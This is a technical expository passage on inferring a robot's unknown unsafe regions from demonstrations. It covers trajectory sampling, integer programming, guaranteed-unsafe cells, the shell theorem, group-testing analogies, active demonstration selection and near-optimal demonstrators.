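Kook and Vempala's bound replaces R² with a quantity that depends on how widely the region spreads in its longest direction. For well-rounded regions, the older bound gives about n³ steps, as *Quantitative Convergence of Hit-and-Run Beyond Log-Concavity via Variational Hypocoercivity* (2026) calculates, and the new one gives about n². The new bound does not help with the long cylinder, which really is that slow to explore.

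The usual remedy for a thin convex region is *rounding*, which *Regularized Dikin Walks for Sampling Truncated Logconcave Measures* (2024) describes as a preprocessing step. Rounding uses a linear stretch and a shift to make the region about equally wide in every direction. For an ellipsoid, the matrix in the quadratic equation gives the exact stretch, so the thinness that a heavy goal penalty creates is easy to undo. No single linear stretch can straighten the Dubins car's region, which is curved as well as thin because the car's position depends on the sine and cosine of its heading.

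For the non-convex walk, Chou and colleagues thicken the region instead. They let the walk visit trajectories that end within 0.01 of the goal but keep only those that end within 0.001. This allows larger steps but means discarding many samples. If the end states were spread evenly through a three-dimensional ball of radius 0.01 around the goal, only about one in a thousand would be kept.

### Replacing the equations with a simulator

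The matrix D₁ requires an explicit linear formula for the dynamics, and for many tasks nobody has an explicit formula, linear or not. When a robot arm pushes a block across a table, for example, the block's motion depends on friction and on exactly where the arm touches it.

*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) removed this requirement. Its walk samples only sequences of controls. A simulator runs each sequence from the start state and returns the resulting trajectory, and the learner checks whether it reaches the goal at a lower cost than the demonstration. The simulator ensures that the motion is physically possible, so the learner doesn't need the equations. Zhang and colleagues later learned the model itself from the demonstrations.

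Sampling can be slow. For a U-shaped unsafe set and a robot with simple known dynamics, Chou and colleagues drew 100,000 trajectories for each segment, and sampling took about 15 seconds per demonstration. They also tested the simulator version on a task in which a robot arm had to push a block without its center of mass entering a forbidden box. Drawing only 1,000 trajectories per demonstration took two hours, or about seven seconds per trajectory.

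Short segments weren't available in the pushing task either. The arm controls the block only by pushing it, so the learner couldn't change a small part of the block's path and then rejoin the demonstration. Every unsafe label therefore applied to a complete trajectory. Chou and colleagues still recovered the forbidden region closely from two demonstrations, but they had told the learner in advance that the region was a box.

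## From unsafe trajectories to guaranteed-unsafe cells

After sampling, the robot has a few demonstrations, which are safe at every state, and up to several hundred thousand cheaper alternatives, each of which is unsafe at at least one unidentified state. It still has no map of the varnish. To build one, Chou and colleagues turn each trajectory into a condition that the map must satisfy. They give these conditions to an integer-programming solver, which looks for whole numbers that satisfy a list of equations and inequalities.

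### The integer program

The learner first divides the constraint space into G cells, z₁ to z_G. For the varnish, the cells are squares of floor. For the slope limit on hilly ground, they were thirty intervals of slope. Each cell z gets a variable O(z), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if safe. Assigning 0 or 1 to every cell defines one possible unsafe set, so there are 2ᴳ possible sets.

The learner then replaces each trajectory with the set of cells its states fall in, and looks for values of O that meet two kinds of condition:

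- for every demonstration, the sum of O(z) over the cells it visits is 0
- for every trajectory labeled unsafe, the sum of O(z) over the cells it visits is at least 1

No variable can be negative, so a sum of 0 over a demonstration makes every cell on it safe. A trajectory labeled unsafe contains at least one unsafe cell, so its sum must be at least 1. The sum can exceed 1 because a shortcut across the varnish may pass through several wet squares.

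The learner has already used the cost function and the dynamics to decide which trajectories to label, so neither appears in the program. Trips to the window and trips to the kitchen can therefore go into the same program, even if the owner minimized a different cost on each, because every trip gives conditions on the same floor.

The program treats each cell as wholly safe or wholly unsafe, but on a badly placed grid a cell can be partly both. Suppose the edge of the varnish runs through the middle of cell M. The owner drives across M's dry half, so O(M) must be 0. A cheaper alternative crosses M's wet half and then an unvisited dry cell N. This alternative is correctly labeled unsafe, but since M now counts as safe, the program can satisfy the condition only by marking N unsafe. The journal paper by Chou and colleagues therefore guarantees a correct result only if no cell contains both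 safe and unsafe states. The examples below assume such a grid.

### Which cells are certain

Usually many unsafe sets satisfy all the conditions. Together they form the *version space*, the machine-learning term for the set of all hypotheses that fit the data. A solver asked for one solution returns an arbitrary member of this space, which may differ from the true unsafe set in many cells. But if the labels are correct, the true set is also a member, so any cell that every member contains must be unsafe. Such a cell is called *guaranteed unsafe*.

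One way to find these cells is to list the whole version space and see where its members agree. Chou and colleagues point out that this can amount to an exhaustive search of all 2ᴳ possibilities, and they propose a shorter method:

1. Pick a cell that no demonstration visits.
2. Add the condition that this cell is safe, O(z) = 0.
3. Ask the solver whether any solution remains.
4. If none does, the cell is guaranteed unsafe. Otherwise it is undecided.
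5. Remove the added condition and go on to the next cell.

This takes at most G runs of the solver, and the runs are independent, so they can be split across many computers. It is still a lot of work, because each run must account for every sampled trajectory and there can be many cells. The plotted floor in the experiment with the U-shaped unsafe set had 1,600.

### An example with seven cells

Suppose a floor has seven cells, A to G. The demonstrations pass through A, B, C and D, so these cells are known to be safe. Nobody has driven through E, F or G, and each could be wet or dry, so there are 2³ = 8 possible unsafe sets.

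The robot now finds a cheaper alternative that passes through A, E and B. Its condition is O(A) + O(E) + O(B) ≥ 1. Since A and B are safe, this reduces to O(E) ≥ 1. E must therefore be unsafe, which leaves four possible sets.

Another cheaper alternative passes through A, F, G and C. The condition reduces to O(F) + O(G) ≥ 1, which excludes only the set in which both F and G are safe, leaving three sets.

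Then the owner makes a new trip through F. This shows that F is safe, so G must be the unsafe cell on the route through A, F, G and C, and only one set remains.

| Newest information | Unsafe sets that remain | Guaranteed unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations visit A, B, C, D | all 8 subsets of {E, F, G} | none |
| A–E–B is unsafe | {E}, {E, F}, {E, G}, {E, F, G} | E |
| A–F–G–C is unsafe | {E, F}, {E, G}, {E, F, G} | E |
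| A demonstration visits F | {E, G} | E, G |

The solver test gives the same answers. In the third row, forcing E to be safe makes the sum for A–E–B 0, so no solution remains and E is guaranteed unsafe. Forcing F to be safe leaves the solution {E, G}, and forcing G to be safe leaves {E, F}, so F and G are undecided.

F is unsafe in two of the three remaining sets. We could conclude that it is unsafe with probability two thirds only if all the sets had been equally likely to begin with, and the five premises don't support that assumption.

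In the last step, the robot learns that G is wet from a trip that did not go through G. A demonstration shows that the cells it visits are safe, so it can also reveal which cell made an earlier trajectory unsafe by ruling out the others.

### A simpler test: look for a witness

We could be certain that E and G were unsafe because each was the only cell not known to be safe on some unsafe trajectory. We call such a trajectory a *witness* for the cell. Any cell with a witness is guaranteed unsafe, because an unsafe trajectory must contain at least one unsafe cell and all its other cells are known to be safe.

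Conversely, if the conditions have a solution, a cell without a witness is never guaranteed unsafe, however many labels it appears in and however those labels overlap. This is because marking another cell unsafe can only raise a sum, so it can never break an "at least 1" condition. Only the conditions from the demonstrations limit how many cells a set may mark unsafe, and they apply only to visited cells.

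To prove the converse, let z be an unvisited cell with no witness, and suppose every cell is unsafe except z and the visited cells. This is the most pessimistic unsafe set that leaves z out and is consistent with the demonstrations. Now take any trajectory labeled unsafe.

- It must pass through at least one unvisited cell. If all its cells were known safe, its sum would always be 0 and the program would have no solution.
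- That cell cannot be z alone, because the trajectory would then be a witness for z.
- So the trajectory passes through some unvisited cell other than z. The pessimistic set marks that cell unsafe, and the trajectory's condition holds.

The pessimistic set is therefore in the version space, and it marks z safe. So z is not guaranteed unsafe, which completes the proof.

In the third row of the table, the pessimistic set that leaves out F is {E, G}. This set satisfies both labels, so no way of combining them could have proved F unsafe.

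In an appendix, Chou and colleagues use one direction of this result as part of another proof. They note that to establish that one state of a trajectory is unsafe, the learner must know that all its other states are safe. They also observe in their journal paper that on a grid, only learning that a cell is safe can imply that another cell is unsafe; learning that a cell is unsafe never does. The witness test explains why. Safe cells can turn a label into a witness, but an unsafe cell satisfies every label it appears in, so those labels leave the other cells on their trajectories free to be safe or unsafe.

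On a plain grid, the learner can do this without a solver. It counts the unvisited cells on each labeled trajectory, and if there is only one, it marks that cell unsafe. When a new demonstration arrives, the learner subtracts the newly visited cells from the counts of the trajectories that pass through them, which may reduce some counts to one. If a count falls to zero, the data are inconsistent, so at least one label or demonstration is wrong.

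Even finding a single consistent unsafe set requires no search, because the set of all unvisited cells is always a solution if there is one. Liu and colleagues warned about this trivial solution. No number of unsafe labels can rule it out, so with a plain grid, we can never prove that an unvisited cell is safe.

Short segments are useful because they often provide a witness immediately, whereas a trajectory with ten unvisited cells becomes a witness only after demonstrations have passed through nine of those cells.

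### The same problem in blood testing

Statisticians have studied this puzzle in a different setting. Suppose a few soldiers in an army have an infection. Instead of testing every soldier, doctors can mix blood from several soldiers and test the mixture. A negative result shows that nobody in the pool is infected, and a positive result shows that at least one person is. This method is called *group testing*. *Group testing algorithms* (Aldridge, Baldassini and Johnson, 2013) traces it to Dorfman.

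The soldiers correspond to cells, the negative pools to demonstrations, and the positive pools to trajectories labeled unsafe. Aldridge and colleagues use the same conditions, a sum of 0 for each negative pool and at least 1 for each positive pool. They also use the witness test, which they call "definite defectives". If only one person in a positive pool could be infected, that person is infected. The rule never labels a healthy soldier as infected, but it can miss an infected soldier if every pool he was in included someone else who could also be infected.

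The textbook *Group Testing* (2019) has an example with seven items and five tests. Two of the tests are negative, so items 1, 3, 5 and 6 are not defective. Item 2 is the only remaining candidate in one positive test and item 4 in another, so both are certainly defective. The third positive test contains items 2, 4 and 7, so it would be positive whether or not item 7 is defective. Of the 128 possible sets of defective items, only {2, 4} and {2, 4, 7} fit the results.

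The two fields differ in what they do with undecided cases. Infection is rare in the situations that Aldridge and colleagues consider, so their algorithm declares every undecided soldier healthy. They proved that, for pools composed at random, the algorithm is close to optimal if the number of infected people is at least about the square root of the number tested. The same default is risky for a robot, because varnish may cover much of the floor and driving into an undecided square could damage it.

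Doctors can also pool any soldiers they like, whereas a trajectory's cells have to form a route that the robot can follow. *Group Testing* describes a closer analogy, the search for faulty links in a computer network. An engineer sends a packet along a route, and if it arrives, every link on the route works. The engineer cannot test an arbitrary set of links, because each test has to follow a connected path. The constraint learner has even less freedom, because its path must also be cheaper than a demonstration to count as a positive test.

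### How much the labels help on a 5 × 5 grid

On the 5 × 5 grid with the U-shaped unsafe set, the demonstrator can step to any of the eight neighboring squares. Chou and colleagues counted the unsafe sets that remained after each of the four demonstrations. Because they had listed the shorter paths instead of sampling them, the counts don't depend on how well a random walk explored the alternatives.

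| Demonstrations | Sets consistent with the safe squares alone | Sets consistent with the safe squares and the unsafe labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

Each number in the middle column is a power of two because every unvisited square can be safe or unsafe independently of the others. The first count is 2¹⁸, so the first demonstration visited seven of the 25 squares. The second demonstration added six new squares, and the third and fourth added two each, leaving eight unvisited.

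The unsafe labels reduced the count by a factor of about 22 after one demonstration and about 85 after two. The factor then stayed at 85, so the unsafe labels from the third and fourth demonstrations added nothing to what the earlier labels and the new safe squares had already excluded.

This follows from the property behind the witness test, that marking more squares unsafe can't break a label. The last two demonstrations visited four new squares. We can mark any subset of those four unsafe in any of the final three sets and still satisfy everything the robot knew after two demonstrations. That gives 2⁴ = 16 possibilities for each set and 3 × 16 = 48 in total, the number in the table. If the later labels had excluded even one further set, there would have been at least 4 × 16 = 64 sets after two demonstrations.

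All the later gains therefore came from learning that four more squares were safe. A demonstration with many cheaper alternatives can still add little if the learner could already infer its labels.

Six of the eight unvisited squares are unsafe in all three final sets. Of the other two squares, both are unsafe in one set, only the first in another, and only the second in the third. Both are in the true unsafe set.

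More demonstrations cannot resolve the ambiguity. Both squares are unsafe, so the demonstrator will never enter either one, and neither can become known to be safe. The only other way to resolve it is to find a witness for one of the squares, which is a path that passes through that square, otherwise stays on safe squares, and is shorter than the best safe path between the same endpoints. Chou and colleagues report that no start and goal give such a path. The ambiguity comes from the cost function, and a demonstrator who minimized a different cost on the same grid might have resolved it.

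### Filling in the undecided cells

A planner may have to decide whether to cross cells that the data don't show to be safe or unsafe. Avoiding every unvisited cell restricts the robot to the floor the demonstrations covered, but if the planner avoids only the guaranteed-unsafe cells, the robot may drive into varnish. A *prior*, an assumption about what unsafe sets usually look like, provides a way to choose among the members of the version space.

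Chou and colleagues express the prior as an energy function E, which assigns low values to plausible unsafe sets. For example, E might be lower for sets that form a single piece without holes, or it might penalize unsafe cells where obstacles are unlikely. The program keeps its two kinds of condition, but the solver now has to find the lowest-energy solution.

Their experiments used a smoothness prior. Write N(zᵢ) for the cells that share an edge with zᵢ. The energy is

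E = Σᵢ Σ_{zⱼ ∈ N(zᵢ)} (O(zᵢ) − O(zⱼ))².

Two neighboring cells add to the energy only if one is safe and the other is unsafe. Each such pair adds 2, because the sum counts it once from each side. The energy therefore measures the length of the border between safe and unsafe cells, so the solver tends to produce compact patches rather than scattered squares.

For example, suppose an unsafe label leaves two candidates, P and Q, which are not next to each other. P shares one edge with a guaranteed-unsafe cell and three with safe cells. All four of Q's neighbors are safe. Counting each mismatched pair of neighbors once, the possibilities compare as follows:

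| Cells marked unsafe | Mismatches around P | Mismatches around Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Q only | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| P and Q | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The solver marks P because it extends the wet patch already marked. This is a sensible guess about varnish, but the label is equally consistent with marking Q. If a separate splash landed on Q, the map is wrong about both cells, and a robot using it may drive through the splash. The earlier conditions still hold, so guaranteed-unsafe cells remain unsafe and visited cells remain safe. But in the undecided cells the map depends on the prior, and Chou and colleagues say it is not guaranteed to be correct there.

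The smoothness prior can still be accurate. In the U-shape experiment, it recovered the entire unsafe set without error from 11 demonstrations, although the guaranteed-unsafe cells covered much less of it. The prior prefers short borders, which suits a solid U made of thick bars because it has long stretches of adjacent unsafe cells. Chou and colleagues could confirm the result because they had drawn the U themselves, but a robot in an unfamiliar apartment could not check its result this way. They also tried a version that allows values between 0 and 1, which later handles labels that are only probably correct.

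Another common prior favors the smallest possible unsafe set. This makes sense in group testing because, if each person is infected independently with the same small probability, the smallest set that explains the results is also the most probable, as *Group Testing* notes. But floor squares aren't independent, since a square next to a puddle is more likely to be wet than one across the room. On the 5 × 5 grid, the smallest-set rule would choose one of the two sets with seven unsafe squares, but the true set has eight. In the example with cells A to G, the rule could not choose between {E, F} and {E, G} after the two labels.

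Priors also make the solver necessary. The witness test works because the learner can mark any number of additional cells unsafe without making a solution worse. A smoothness prior penalizes every new stretch of border, so whether to mark one cell depends on how the cells around it are marked. The smallest-set prior penalizes every unsafe cell, so the learner has to account for all the labels with as few cells as possible. This is the *set cover* problem of finding the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every item on a list. Here, the items are the labeled trajectories, and each unvisited cell stands for the set of trajectories that pass through it. Set cover is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly, so Aldridge and colleagues treat the smallest-set rule mainly as a benchmark for faster methods.

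A solver is also useful when the learner knows the general shape of the unsafe set. In the parametric version of their method, Chou and colleagues describe the set with a few parameters θ, such as the positions of a box's sides, and look for values of θ that put every demonstrated state outside the set and at least one state of every trajectory labeled unsafe inside it. Unsafe labels can now prove that other states are *safe*, which is impossible on a plain grid. Suppose the unsafe set is a single interval on a line, two demonstrated states lie at 1 and 4, and a trajectory labeled unsafe has its only uncertain states at 2 and 3. The interval must contain 2 or 3 but neither 1 nor 4, so it lies entirely between 1 and 4, and every state below 1 or above 4 is safe even if no trajectory has visited it. The witness test no longer finds every state that is guaranteed safe or unsafe, because the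 learner can't mark an isolated state unsafe without moving a side of the box. Chou and colleagues instead use the solver to check whether a given state can be safe and whether it can be unsafe, and classify it as guaranteed safe, guaranteed unsafe or undecided. The journal paper reports that when they described the U as a union of three boxes, they recovered it exactly with six of the original 11 demonstrations. The additional conclusions can be wrong if the assumed shape is wrong. With just two boxes, which cannot form a U, the learner fitted the early demonstrations but marked some safe states as guaranteed unsafe.

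## How much of the unsafe set can be proved unsafe

Even if every premise about the demonstrator holds and the owner will drive as many trips as the robot asks for, the robot may be unable to prove that the whole patch of varnish is wet. A path that reaches the middle of a large patch has already crossed wet squares near the edge, and any one of those squares would explain why the path is unsafe.

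### The shell theorem

Chou and colleagues made this precise in a 2018 paper. Let Δx be the greatest distance the system can move in one step. On a grid, the learner can prove a state unsafe only if it lies within Δx of the unsafe set's boundary.

The proof uses the witness test from the previous section. Suppose a cell is guaranteed unsafe, and assume for now that no cell is part wet and part dry.

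1. The cell has a witness, which is a trajectory labeled unsafe whose other cells are all known to be safe.
2. The witness begins at the demonstration's start, which is safe. Let xᵢ be its first state inside the unsafe cell. The state before it, xᵢ₋₁, is safe.
3. The system moved from xᵢ₋₁ to xᵢ in one step, so the two states are at most Δx apart.
4. The straight line between them runs from a safe point to an unsafe one, so it crosses the boundary somewhere. The crossing point is at most Δx from xᵢ.

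Strictly, this places the state xᵢ in the shell. The rest of its cell may reach deeper, by at most the cell's diagonal.

In the one-waypoint example, a single demonstration proved a whole disc unsafe, including its center. This is consistent with the theorem because steps in that example could have any length.

More data cannot remove the limit. Imagine a second apartment in which the varnish forms a ring of thickness Δx around an island of dry floor. The robot can't step over the ring, so no safe trip that starts and ends outside the patch can reach the island. This apartment therefore has the same safe trips as the one with the solid patch, and an optimal owner can drive the same routes in both. No algorithm could use such demonstrations to tell the two apartments apart, whatever objective the owner minimizes.

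The robot can rule out the island if it knows something about the patch's shape. A solid box has no hole, so if the robot knows that the patch is a solid box and that two points are wet, it can conclude that the smallest box containing both points is wet. Chou and colleagues prove the corresponding limit for known shapes, which is that the learner can prove unsafe at most what it could prove unsafe if it knew the entire shell was unsafe. If the shape is a box, this limit is the whole box.

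Shape assumptions also make some problems manageable that are too large for a grid. In one simulated experiment, a robot arm with seven joints had to keep its gripper inside a box of permitted positions and hold two of its tilt angles within 3 degrees of level, as if carrying a full cup. The constraint space had six dimensions, so a grid with only ten cells per dimension would have had a million cells. With the permitted poses assumed to form a box, the learner recovered the constraint almost exactly from seven optimal demonstrations. In another experiment, it recovered limits on a quadrotor's three angular velocities exactly from two optimal demonstrations.

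On a grid, the shell gets thinner as the time step gets shorter. In the limit of continuous motion, Δx goes to zero and only the boundary of the unsafe set can be proved unsafe. A continuous path that goes any distance into the varnish contains infinitely many wet points, and the robot can't single out any one of them as unsafe.

### What the cost and the dynamics rule out

The shell theorem gives an upper limit on how much of the unsafe set can be proved unsafe, and the learner often proves much less. Chou and colleagues point out that for some cost functions the provable region can become arbitrarily small.

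Path length is a common cost function with this weakness. If the owner drives in a straight line, no shorter path exists between any two points on the line, so the robot has no cheaper alternative to sample. Even if the owner drove along the edge of the varnish, the robot would learn only that the floor under its wheels was dry.

For the sum of squared step lengths, we can work out which single states are provable. Suppose a witness has one unsafe state w, and let a and b be the safe states just before and after it. The cost of the two steps is

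|w − a|² + |b − w|² = 2|w − m|² + ½|b − a|²,

where m is the midpoint between a and b. Moving w to m therefore never raises the cost. If m were safe, the new trajectory would be safe throughout and cheaper than the demonstration, which contradicts the demonstrator's optimality. So the robot can prove w unsafe this way only if the midpoint of its two safe neighbors is itself unsafe.

The test fails at a point just inside a long straight edge of the varnish if the far side of the patch and the nearest corner are more than a step away. Both safe neighbors then lie on the dry side of the edge, so their midpoint does too.

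The test can succeed at a corner. Suppose a large patch covers all points with x < 0 and y < 0, with its corner at (0, 0), and the robot can move at most 0.5 per step. The ower must drive in two steps from (−0.4, 0) on one edge to (0, −0.4) on the other. Points exactly on the edge count as dry. The midpoint, (−0.2, −0.2), is wet. The nearest dry points to it are (−0.2, 0) and (0, −0.2), each 0.2 away, so an optimal owner uses one of them. Any waypoint less than 0.2 from the midpoint would have had a lower cost, and all such waypoints are within reach. The demonstration therefore proves that the disc of radius 0.2 around the midpoint is unsafe. The deepest part of the disc is about 0.34 from the nearest edge, which is inside the shell of thickness 0.5.

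Restrictive dynamics can also leave the learner with nothing to sample. Chou and colleagues state a necessary condition: when the learner fixes the two ends of a segment, the dynamics must allow at least one state in between to vary. Otherwise the demonstrated segment is the only possible one. For example, a car that travels at exactly 1 unit per second can reach a point 5 units away in 5 seconds only by driving straight. The condition isn't sufficient, because every other possible segment might have a higher cost than the demonstrated one.

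### When a guaranteed-unsafe cell really is unsafe

So far we have assumed that the grid represents the varnish and the trajectories accurately. If it doesn't, the learner can mark a dry cell as guaranteed unsafe even though every premise about the demonstrator is true.

The first requirement is *grid alignment*, which means that no cell contains both safe and unsafe states in its interior. This is enough for a system that moves in discrete steps, because every trajectory labeled unsafe has at least one truly unsafe state, and the cell around that state is unsafe throughout. The true unsafe set, drawn on the grid, therefore satisfies every condition in the integer program, so it contains every guaranteed-unsafe cell.

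A system that moves continuously also needs *sufficiently fine time sampling*. The learner records a trajectory at a finite number of moments, and at least one must fall in each cell the trajectory passes through. Suppose a cheaper route crosses the wet varnish for half a second, but the robot records its position only once a second, before and after the crossing. The route is unsafe, but the integer program receives only the recorded cells, which are all dry, and requires at least one of them to be unsafe. If demonstrations have visited all but one of these cells, the learner wrongly marks the remaining cell as guaranteed unsafe.

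Chou and colleagues limit how far such mistakes can reach by padding the unsafe set, which means extending it outward by a fixed distance. The padding depends on two lengths:

- R* is the radius of the smallest ball that can hold the largest grid cell. For square cells, it is half the diagonal.
- D* is the greatest distance between any two points on the same sampled segment.

D* matters because a segment labeled unsafe enters the unsafe set somewhere, so none of its recorded points can be more than D* from an unsafe state. Their theorem gives these guarantees for continuous motion:

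| Grid aligned? | Time sampling fine enough? | Guaranteed-unsafe cells lie within |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the true unsafe set |
| no | yes | the unsafe set padded by R* |
| no | no | the unsafe set padded by D* + R* |

The last two bounds seem slightly too small. If the unsafe set touches only one corner of a square cell, the opposite corner is a full diagonal, 2R*, away. The middle row also doesn't account for cells M and N in the previous section, where a demonstration through the dry half of M made the program mark the dry cell N unsafe. N could be anywhere on the alternative route, so R* does not limit its distance from the varnish. Padding by D* + 2R* covers both cases.

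For a constraint on a feature such as slope, the padding also depends on how quickly the feature changes. If moving one unit changes the feature by at most L, Chou and colleagues multiply the padding by L.

For discrete steps, Chou and colleagues' 2018 paper instead required the unsafe set to be at least Δx thick, on the reasoning that the learner would then mark only states inside it. The journal version replaced this condition with grid alignment. Thickness doesn't prevent the errors described above, since even a large patch can have an edge that runs through a cell. It also isn't needed on an aligned grid. A strip of varnish one cell wide causes no false conclusions there, even if the robot can step over it, because the constraint applies only to the states where the robot lands.

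The journal version also uses a different measure of a segment's spread. The earlier bound was the system's greatest speed multiplied by the segment's duration, while D* is the distance between points the segment visits. If a car drives in a tight circle for ten seconds, it covers a long distance, but the segment's D* is small.

If a later demonstration passes through a cell that was wrongly marked unsafe because of a labeled trajectory, the integer program may have no solution. Chou and colleagues then trust the demonstration and delete the labeled trajectory. They report that in practice this removes wrongly marked cells from the unsafe set as demonstrations accumulate.

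### Four experiments with optimal demonstrations

Chou and colleagues tested the grid method on three maps and one range of slopes. For each map, they plotted the guaranteed-unsafe cells separately from a complete reconstruction, in which the smoothness prior filled in the undecided cells.

| Experiment | Demonstrations | Guaranteed-unsafe cells | Reconstruction with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
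| U-shaped unsafe set | 11 | a small part of the U, with no false cells | exact |
| Two polygons | 5 | a part of the polygons, with no false cells | similar to the U |
| One polygon, Dubins car | 15 | a part of the polygon, plus some false cells outside it | almost exact |

In the U-shape experiment, the control moves the robot directly by at most 0.5 per step, and the cost is the sum of squared step lengths. The cells are 0.1 wide, so the shell is about five cells thick. As the midpoint test predicts, the learner can't prove the area near the long straight edges unsafe. Chou and colleagues explain that no cheaper path has just one state there.

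In the second experiment, the demonstrator controls its acceleration, which makes the system a *double integrator*. The state is a position and a velocity along each of two axes, and the cost is the sum of the squared changes in these four numbers. The permitted accelerations are large enough for one step from rest to cross the map, which is about 6 units by 3, so the shell theorem rules out nothing here. The learner still proved only part of the two polygons unsafe, which Chou and colleagues attribute to the cost function and the limited number of demonstrations.

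The third experiment uses the Dubins car, which moves continuously, and the demonstrator minimizes travel time. The grid was aligned with the polygon, but the time sampling was too coarse. The learner marked two blocks of safe cells to the upper left of the polygon as guaranteed unsafe. Chou and colleagues trace these blocks to sampled routes that detoured through an area no demonstration had visited, then made up the time by cutting through the polygon. The shortcut made these routes unsafe, but the integer program marked cells on the detour as unsafe instead.

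For this experiment, D* is 7.85 and R* is 0.35, so the padding is 8.2. The map is only about 8 units wide, so padding the polygon by that much covers all or nearly all of the map, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing. The actual errors were much smaller than the bound allows, as Chou and colleagues observe, but a robot in an unfamiliar place couldn't rely on that. They also note that sampling time finely enough would be straightforward as long as the cells are not too small.

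The learner also proved less of the polygon's lower part unsafe, because most demonstrations had starts and goals that made it hard to sample possible routes through that area. Chou and colleagues report that more demonstrations reduce this problem. Still, adding a demonstration can temporarily make the map worse, and their learning curve for the reconstruction has spikes where a new demonstration led to misclassified cells.

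The reconstruction's "near zero" error depends partly on how the error is measured. The measure takes the square root of the summed squared errors and then divides by the number of cells, so a map of 256 cells with nine wrong has an error of about 0.012, although 3.5 percent of its cells are wrong.

In the fourth experiment, on hilly ground, the learner recovered the slope limit of 0.05 from a single demonstration. The shell theorem applies to slopes too. A car that drives continuously from gentle ground onto a slope of 0.12 must cross every slope in between. With sufficiently fine time sampling, a witness could therefore exist only for the first interval above 0.05. To mark the steeper intervals unsafe, the learner needs either records that skip the slopes in between or an assumption such as the smoothness prior. A natural assumption here is that any slope steeper than an unsafe one is also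 unsafe.

### Choosing the next demonstration

The robot usually can't change the owner's cost function or its own dynamics, but it may be able to choose where the next trip starts and ends. In the corner example, the robot could prove a whole disc unsafe because the start and goal were on different sides of the corner; it could have proved nothing unsafe if they had been on the same side with a dry straight line between them. Some points stay undecided whatever trips the robot asks for, such as those in the two undecided squares on the 5 × 5 grid.

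*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* automates the choice. Its method represents the constraint as an unknown function that is positive at unsafe points, negative at safe ones and zero on the boundary. The learner estimates this function with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a best guess at every point and a measure of uncertainty around it. Each round has four steps:

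1. The learner fits the model to the demonstrations so far and draws several plausible constraint functions from it.
2. For each function, it finds the point on the predicted boundary where the model is most uncertain.
3. It chooses starts and goals for which a short path would probably press against the obstacle at that point.
4. The demonstrator performs these tasks, and the learner adds the results to its data.

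The third step depends on the obstacle's shape near the chosen point. If the obstacle bulges outward there, the learner draws a line just under the surface and parallel to it. It follows the line in both directions until it reaches probably safe ground, and uses those two places as the start and the goal. A short path between them has to go over the bulge. If the surface curves the other way, the learner searches along a line perpendicular to it instead. It doesn't know the shape in advance, so it requests demonstrations of both kinds.

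The tests compared the active learner with one that chose starts and goals at random. In one set, a simulated unicycle robot had to avoid obstacles with complicated outlines, and each learner then classified 2,500 points as safe or unsafe. The active learner made 1, 0 and 11 errors on three obstacles, while the random one made 53, 22 and 127. For a simulated quadcopter and an hourglass-shaped obstacle, the active learner classified 99.2 percent of 27,000 points correctly and the random one 94.2 percent. The difference was smaller for a double integrator and a rectangular obstacle, where the active learner scored 97.6 percent and the random one 96.9 percent.

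These figures measure the accuracy of a complete map, so we can't compare them directly with the number of guaranteed-unsafe cells. The learner assumes only that each demonstration is locally optimal, and it doesn't sample lower-cost trajectories. At each state, it checks whether the known constraints alone rule out every small change that would lower the cost. If they don't, the hidden constraint must block the remaining changes, so the state lies on the boundary of the unsafe set. That conclusion is proved under the method's assumptions. The Gaussian process then estimates the rest of the boundary from these points and the directions in which the constraint blocks movement, and that estimate can be wrong.

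In their 2020 paper on local optimality, Chou and colleagues compared how much a learner can prove unsafe by assuming that demonstrations are globally optimal or only locally optimal. Every globally optimal demonstration is also locally optimal, but global optimality also implies that all cheaper trajectories are unsafe. A learner that assumes global optimality would therefore prove at least as much of the unsafe set as one that assumes only local optimality, if it could sample all of those trajectories.

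They illustrate the difference with demonstrations that bend around a box. A learner that uses cheaper alternatives can prove that part of the box is unsafe. A learner that assumes only local optimality cannot prove any area unsafe, because a horizontal wall with no thickness, touching the middle state of each path, would also prevent any small improvement.

Local optimality is a weaker premise, but in practice a learner can learn more from it, because using it fully doesn't require searching for other routes. A learner that relies on sampling can find only some of the cheaper trajectories, especially when the dynamics are nonlinear. Chou and colleagues found that their local method learned more than the sampling methods in that situation.

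## Demonstrators who are only near-optimal

Most examples so far have used an optimal demonstrator. People who steer a robot by hand usually do a little worse, because they swing wide around corners or straighten up late. The suboptimality bound δ allows for this. If the robot correctly assumes that its owner's routes cost at most 10 percent more than the best safe route, the inference still works, but it proves less. The size of this loss depends on both δ and the length of the trip.

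### The stricter threshold

The demonstration has cost c, and the best safe trajectory has cost c*. The robot can compute c but not c*. The bound implies only that c* lies between c/(1+δ) and c. An alternative that costs less than c/(1+δ) must be unsafe, because it costs less than the best safe trajectory. An alternative that costs between c/(1+δ) and c may be unsafe, or it may be a safe route that the owner missed.

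In the one-waypoint example, the owner's waypoint (1,1) gave a cost of 4, and a waypoint at distance d from (1,0) costs 2d² + 2. With δ = 0.1, the threshold is 4/1.1, or about 3.64. Suppose the varnish ends at a distance of 0.95. A waypoint there is dry and costs about 3.81. The owner's route costs about 5 percent more, which is within the 10 percent bound. A robot that used 4 as its threshold would wrongly label the dry waypoint unsafe.

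Setting 2d² + 2 below 4/(1+δ) gives

d² < (1 − δ)/(1 + δ).

| δ | Threshold | Radius proved unsafe | Share of the original disc's area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 3.64 | 0.90 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 2.67 | 0.58 | 33% |
| 1 | 2 | none | 0% |

At δ = 1 the robot learns nothing, because the straight route through (1,0) costs 2 and the owner might have taken a route costing twice that even if the floor were completely dry. The robot also learns nothing from any other demonstration that costs at most 1+δ times as much as the lowest-cost route that meets the known constraints.

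No method could prove more points unsafe from this one demonstration. Suppose δ = 0.1 and the wet patch is the open disc of radius 0.90. The best safe route then costs 3.64, and the owner's route is just within the bound. Every point outside the disc is dry in this case, so the robot can't prove any of them unsafe.

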